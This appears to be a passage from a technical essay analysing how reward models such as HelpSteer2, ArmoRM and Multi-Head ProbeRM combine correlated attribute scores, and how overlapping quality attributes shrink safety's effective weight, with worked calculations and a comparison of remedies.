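
Each quality attribute has an effective weight of 3.4 / 14.6, or 23.3%, and the four together have 93.2%. Safety has 1 / 14.6, or 6.8%. If the safety scores have half the standard deviation of the others, safety's share drops to 0.25 / 13.85, or 1.8%. This can easily happen when a developer averages raw ratings and most responses are about equally safe.

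The participation ratio of the five attributes is 1.97, so they have about two effective dimensions. But the composite correlates at 0.97 with average quality and only 0.26 with safety. If the scores are normally distributed, the composite gives the higher score to the higher-quality of two random responses 92% of the time and to the safer one 58% of the time.

Even moderate overlap has a large effect. If the quality attributes correlate at 0.3 instead of 0.8, safety's effective weight is still only 11.6%. Adding quality attributes lowers it further, and with ten of them correlated at 0.8, it is 1.2%.

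Safety's effective weight falls further when safety and quality conflict, as they do on red-team prompts. If safety correlates with each quality attribute at −0.08, the uncorrected figure for BeaverTails, its effective weight is 4.9%. At −0.25, which is within the range after correction for rating error, the effective weight is zero. If the correlation is more negative than that, responses with higher composite scores are less safe on average, even though a higher safety rating raises the score.

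### What effective weights leave out

An effective weight describes an attribute's influence across all responses, so it can be misleading when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose safety is a yes-or-no label, standardized like the other attributes. Its effective weight in the example is 6.8% however many responses are unsafe. But standardizing widens the gap between a safe and an unsafe label when unsafe responses are rare, from 2 points if half of the responses are unsafe to about 10 points if 1% are. With normally distributed quality scores, a random unsafe response has a higher combined score than a random safe one 35% of the time when half are unsafe, but only 3% of the time when 1% are. If the developer leaves the label as 0 or 1, the gap is always 1 point, and the unsafe response has the higher score 42% of the time.

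Paruolo and colleagues raise a different objection, that effective weights can be negative and so aren't true shares of the variance. For roughly linear relationships, they use an attribute's squared correlation with the composite instead. In their example, a dean averages standardized scores for publications, teaching and administration, and the last two correlate at 0.7. The squared correlations are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for teaching, so teaching seems to count nearly three times as much, while the effective weights are 23% and 39%. Squared correlations show a larger gap because each one includes all the variation in the composite that goes along with that attribute. For the same reason, they can add up to more than 1.

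The problem also affects well-known rankings. In the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% and recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10%. Paruolo and colleagues found that recruiters' opinions still correlated more strongly with the final score, with a squared correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for the teacher-student ratio.

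### HelpSteer2's published weights

Wang and colleagues published weights for their Llama 3 70B reward model and for a larger one based on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. The larger model's list has an extra value, apparently because a comma in place of the decimal point split 0.3 in two, so the table uses 0.3.

The effective weights below are calculated from the human ratings in HelpSteer2, using their published standard deviations and correlations with helpfulness. For the missing correlations, the calculation assumes a value of 0.5 between complexity and verbosity and treats all other pairs as related only through helpfulness.

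| Attribute | Weight, 70B | Effective weight, 70B | Weight, 340B | Effective weight, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 39% | 0.30 | 23% |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 48% | 0.74 | 58% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 8% | 0.46 | 12% |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 5% | 0.47 | 6% |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0% | −0.33 | 0% |

In the 70B model's composite, helpfulness and correctness have about half of the total written weight (ignoring the minus sign) but 86% of the effective weight. The effective share stays between 84% and 88% for any correlation between complexity and verbosity from 0 to 0.8. These are estimates for human ratings, but the developers applied the weights to the models' predictions, whose spread and correlations they didn't publish.

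The two sets of weights look quite different, especially for helpfulness, but the resulting composites correlate at 0.998. When attributes overlap this much, many sets of weights give almost the same ranking. The weights that perform best on a benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how important each attribute is.

The verbosity penalty is useful despite the zeros for verbosity, because longer responses tend to get credit for complexity and, to a small extent, for the other attributes. The penalty lowers the 70B composite's correlation with verbosity from 0.15 to almost exactly zero. This result assumes that verbosity and complexity correlate at 0.5.

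Wang and colleagues trained assistants with a composite score that keeps only the 70B weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. By the same calculation, helpfulness and correctness have 91% of the effective weight in this score. In one method, they generated ten responses to each prompt and trained the assistant to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one.

None of these composites includes a safety rating. Even so, the two reward models scored 92.8% and 91.5% on RewardBench's Safety category, which Wang and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that helpful responses may also tend to be safe. Choosing the attribute weights on RewardBench may also have raised these scores.

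### Five equal shares in Multi-Head ProbeRM

Developers still describe the weights they assign to scores as if they were the scores' actual contributions to the result. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) present a reward model that scores each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context, then averages the five scores to get the final reward. They describe each score as making an "exact" contribution of one fifth of its value.

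This is true of the total. If a response gets 4 for clarity, 0.8 points of its reward come from clarity. But a ranking depends on differences between responses. If every response got 4 for clarity, clarity would add 0.8 points to each reward and have no effect on the ranking. The paper doesn't report the standard deviations of the five scores or the correlations between them, so their effective weights can't be calculated.

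One of its experiments does show how much the scores move together. An AI model damaged 200 good responses in five ways, each aimed at one attribute, and human reviewers checked and corrected the edits. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

| Damaged attribute | Drop in its own score | Drop in the final reward | Share of the drop from its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.10 | 30% |
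| Compliance | 0.63 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Clarity | 0.93 | 0.73 | 25% |
| Coverage | 0.14 | 0.09 | 33% |
| Fidelity | 0.17 | 0.13 | 27% |

The last column would be 100% if each edit affected only the score it targeted, and 20% if all five scores fell equally. The results are much closer to 20%, so most of the penalty for a fault comes from scores for other attributes. Some of this is probably justified, since a muddled answer may also fail to follow instructions. The targeted score still fell the most in every case, so the scores aren't interchangeable.

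Edits that damaged clarity lowered the reward about seven times as much as edits that damaged accuracy. The clarity edits may have been more severe, but if they weren't, the difference would be worrying in a composite with equal weights.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also trained a version with a single output to predict the average of the five target scores. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, it averaged 66.42%, compared with 67.04% for the version with five outputs. This small gap is weak evidence about whether the attributes matter separately, because each output is close to a linear formula, and in ordinary linear regression, averaging five predictions gives exactly the same result as predicting the average.

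The model has no safety score. Its instructions mention "disallowed content" in only one of 25 detailed rules, under compliance. If a developer added safety as a sixth standardized score, and the other five correlated with each other at 0.8, safety would have an effective weight of 4.5%.

### Remedies and what they cost

AI judges that score responses against long lists of attributes have the same problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues that equal weights let several minor attributes outweigh an essential one, and reward the same property more than once when attributes overlap. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes removing redundant attributes and reweighting the rest to account for their correlations.

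The table compares several remedies on the worked example. A developer generates ten responses and picks the one with the highest composite score, and the last two columns show how many standard deviations better that response is than an average one. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores.

| Composite | Effective weight of safety | Average gain per quality attribute | Gain in safety |
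|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.8% | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| Safety weighted 1.84 times each quality attribute | 20% | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Safety weighted 3.69 times each quality attribute | 50% | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Three quality attributes dropped | 50% | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Quality attributes averaged first | 54% | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Adjusted for correlations | 46% | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Reweighting is the most direct remedy. The quality group has a variance of 13.6, so safety needs about 3.7 (√13.6) times each quality weight to contribute as much variance as the whole group. To contribute 20% of the combined score's variance, the share the original formula seemed to give it, safety needs 1.84 times each quality weight. These multipliers are correct only for one set of responses. If the standard deviation of safety halves, they double.

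**Dropping attributes** saves money because raters give fewer scores, but it makes the composite noisier. In the table, dropping three quality attributes gives safety the same effective weight as a multiplier of 3.69, but quality improves by only 0.92 instead of 1.00. Dropping them also discards anything they measured separately.

**Averaging within a factor first** keeps all the ratings. The developer averages the four quality attributes into one score, then averages that score with safety. Safety's share is slightly above 50% because averaging the quality attributes reduces their variance to 0.85. Standardizing the quality average would make the shares equal. The developer still has to decide which attributes belong together, which is hard because four or five attributes are too few to test the grouping. Giving each factor equal weight is also a value judgment, and it would be a strange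 one if the second factor were verbosity.

**Adjusting for correlations** replaces the written weights with ones calculated from the correlation matrix R. In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) multiply the intended weights W by the inverse of R, giving R⁻¹W. With equal intended weights, every attribute then has the same correlation with the composite. In the worked example, safety's weight becomes 3.4 times each quality weight. Beauducel and Kock define equal contributions as equal squared correlations, so safety's effective weight isn't 20%.

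This method can penalize a desirable attribute when two attributes are nearly identical. Suppose a developer wants correctness to count twice as much as helpfulness, as measured by each rating's squared correlation with the composite. In HelpSteer2, where the two ratings correlate at 0.943, the formula gives correctness a weight of 0.47 and helpfulness a weight of −0.33, so a response would lose points for being more helpful. The composite would correlate at 0.82 with correctness and 0.58 with helpfulness, both lower than the correlation between the two ratings.

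The composite is this poor because it depends heavily on the small difference between the two ratings. That difference accounts for only 3% of their variance, and given the reliability estimates above, all of it could be rating error. Fully decorrelating the two attributes means giving their sum and difference equal variance, which would magnify the difference almost sixfold relative to the sum.

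Negative weights also occur in other fields. *Composite Scores for Transplant Center Evaluation* (2022) tried a method that gives less weight to highly correlated measures, found that some weights could become negative, and chose an alternative that keeps them positive. Paruolo and colleagues proved that only one set of weights can produce any given target ratios among the squared correlations, so if any of those weights is negative, no set of positive weights can reach the targets.

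With a **minimum threshold**, the developer rejects every response with a safety score below a cutoff and ranks the rest by quality. Unlike a weighted sum, this prevents a response from making up for poor safety with enough quality. The BeaverTails harmlessness rankings followed a rule of this kind.

A threshold works well only if safety scores are accurate near the cutoff. If the scores are normally distributed with a reliability of 0.7, and the developer rejects the lowest 5%, only about 54% of the rejected responses are truly among the least safe 5%. The others are safer responses that scored too low because of measurement error, and an equal number of the least safe responses pass. A threshold also doesn't reward an assistant for becoming safer once its responses pass.

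### How ArmoRM combines 19 scores

The reward model ArmoRM has 19 attributes from eight datasets, including all five from HelpSteer, the four from UltraFeedback plus its overall score, and only one safety label. Its developers kept near-duplicates, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different raters had scored them with different instructions. If all 19 attributes had equal weights and the other 18 had an average correlation of 0.5, a safety attribute unrelated to them would account for only 0.6% of the variance in the combined score.

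*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* describes how ArmoRM turns its scores into one number. It first removes the connection with length, because most of the 19 scores correlate strongly with verbosity. From each score, it subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score:

adjusted score = original score − λ × verbosity score

The developers chose a separate λ for each attribute so that the adjusted score has zero Spearman (rank) correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. A small neural network, called a gating network, then weights the 19 adjusted scores using only the prompt as input. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The developers trained the network on pairs of responses with known preferences. It is meant to give safety a large weight for a prompt that could easily lead to a harmful answer and a very small one for a math problem.

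ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-output reward model it was built from. The paper doesn't report how much of the gain came from each step.

A score that has zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback may not have zero correlation on other data. With ordinary correlations, the λ that achieves this for the human helpfulness ratings is the verbosity slope given earlier, which was 0.27 in HelpSteer but 0.10 in HelpSteer2. Using HelpSteer's value on HelpSteer2 would leave the adjusted helpfulness score with a correlation of −0.10 with verbosity, so it would penalize longer responses. Using HelpSteer2's value on HelpSteer would leave a correlation of 0.16, so the score would still favor longer responses.

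The correlation can also change during training. If an assistant learns to write longer answers because they score well, its responses no longer resemble the ones used to choose λ. Even on UltraFeedback, the final score could correlate with verbosity. The gating weights change with the prompt, and a weighted sum of scores can have a nonzero rank correlation with verbosity even when each separate score has none. *reward-lens* tested ArmoRM for length bias and found almost none, but it used only three pairs of responses.

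Removing verbosity also leaves the other overlaps in place, so the gating network has to keep 18 other scores from outweighing safety. The network takes only the prompt as input, so it can't give safety more weight when an innocent question gets a dangerous answer.

### Reasons to keep the overlap

Averaging repeated measurements of the same quality reduces random error. In the worked example, if the attributes share only a common quality factor and their errors are independent, that factor accounts for 80% of the variance in one attribute but 94% in the average of all four. The benefit is smaller if the same rater gave all four scores.

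*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write lists of attributes from the perspective of several roles, and deletes only exact duplicates. It argues that agreement between roles can be a sign that an attribute is important, so merging similar attributes could give it too little influence. Having a model decide which attributes are redundant could also introduce mistakes. The agreement is weaker evidence if one model plays all the roles, since it may produce similar attributes whatever the role.

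Developers may also want quality to dominate. For an assistant that writes spreadsheet formulas, an effective weight of 6.8% for safety could be more than enough. A general-purpose assistant also gets harmful requests, so its developers should calculate the effective weights separately for those requests. In either case, the calculation should use differences between responses to the same prompt.
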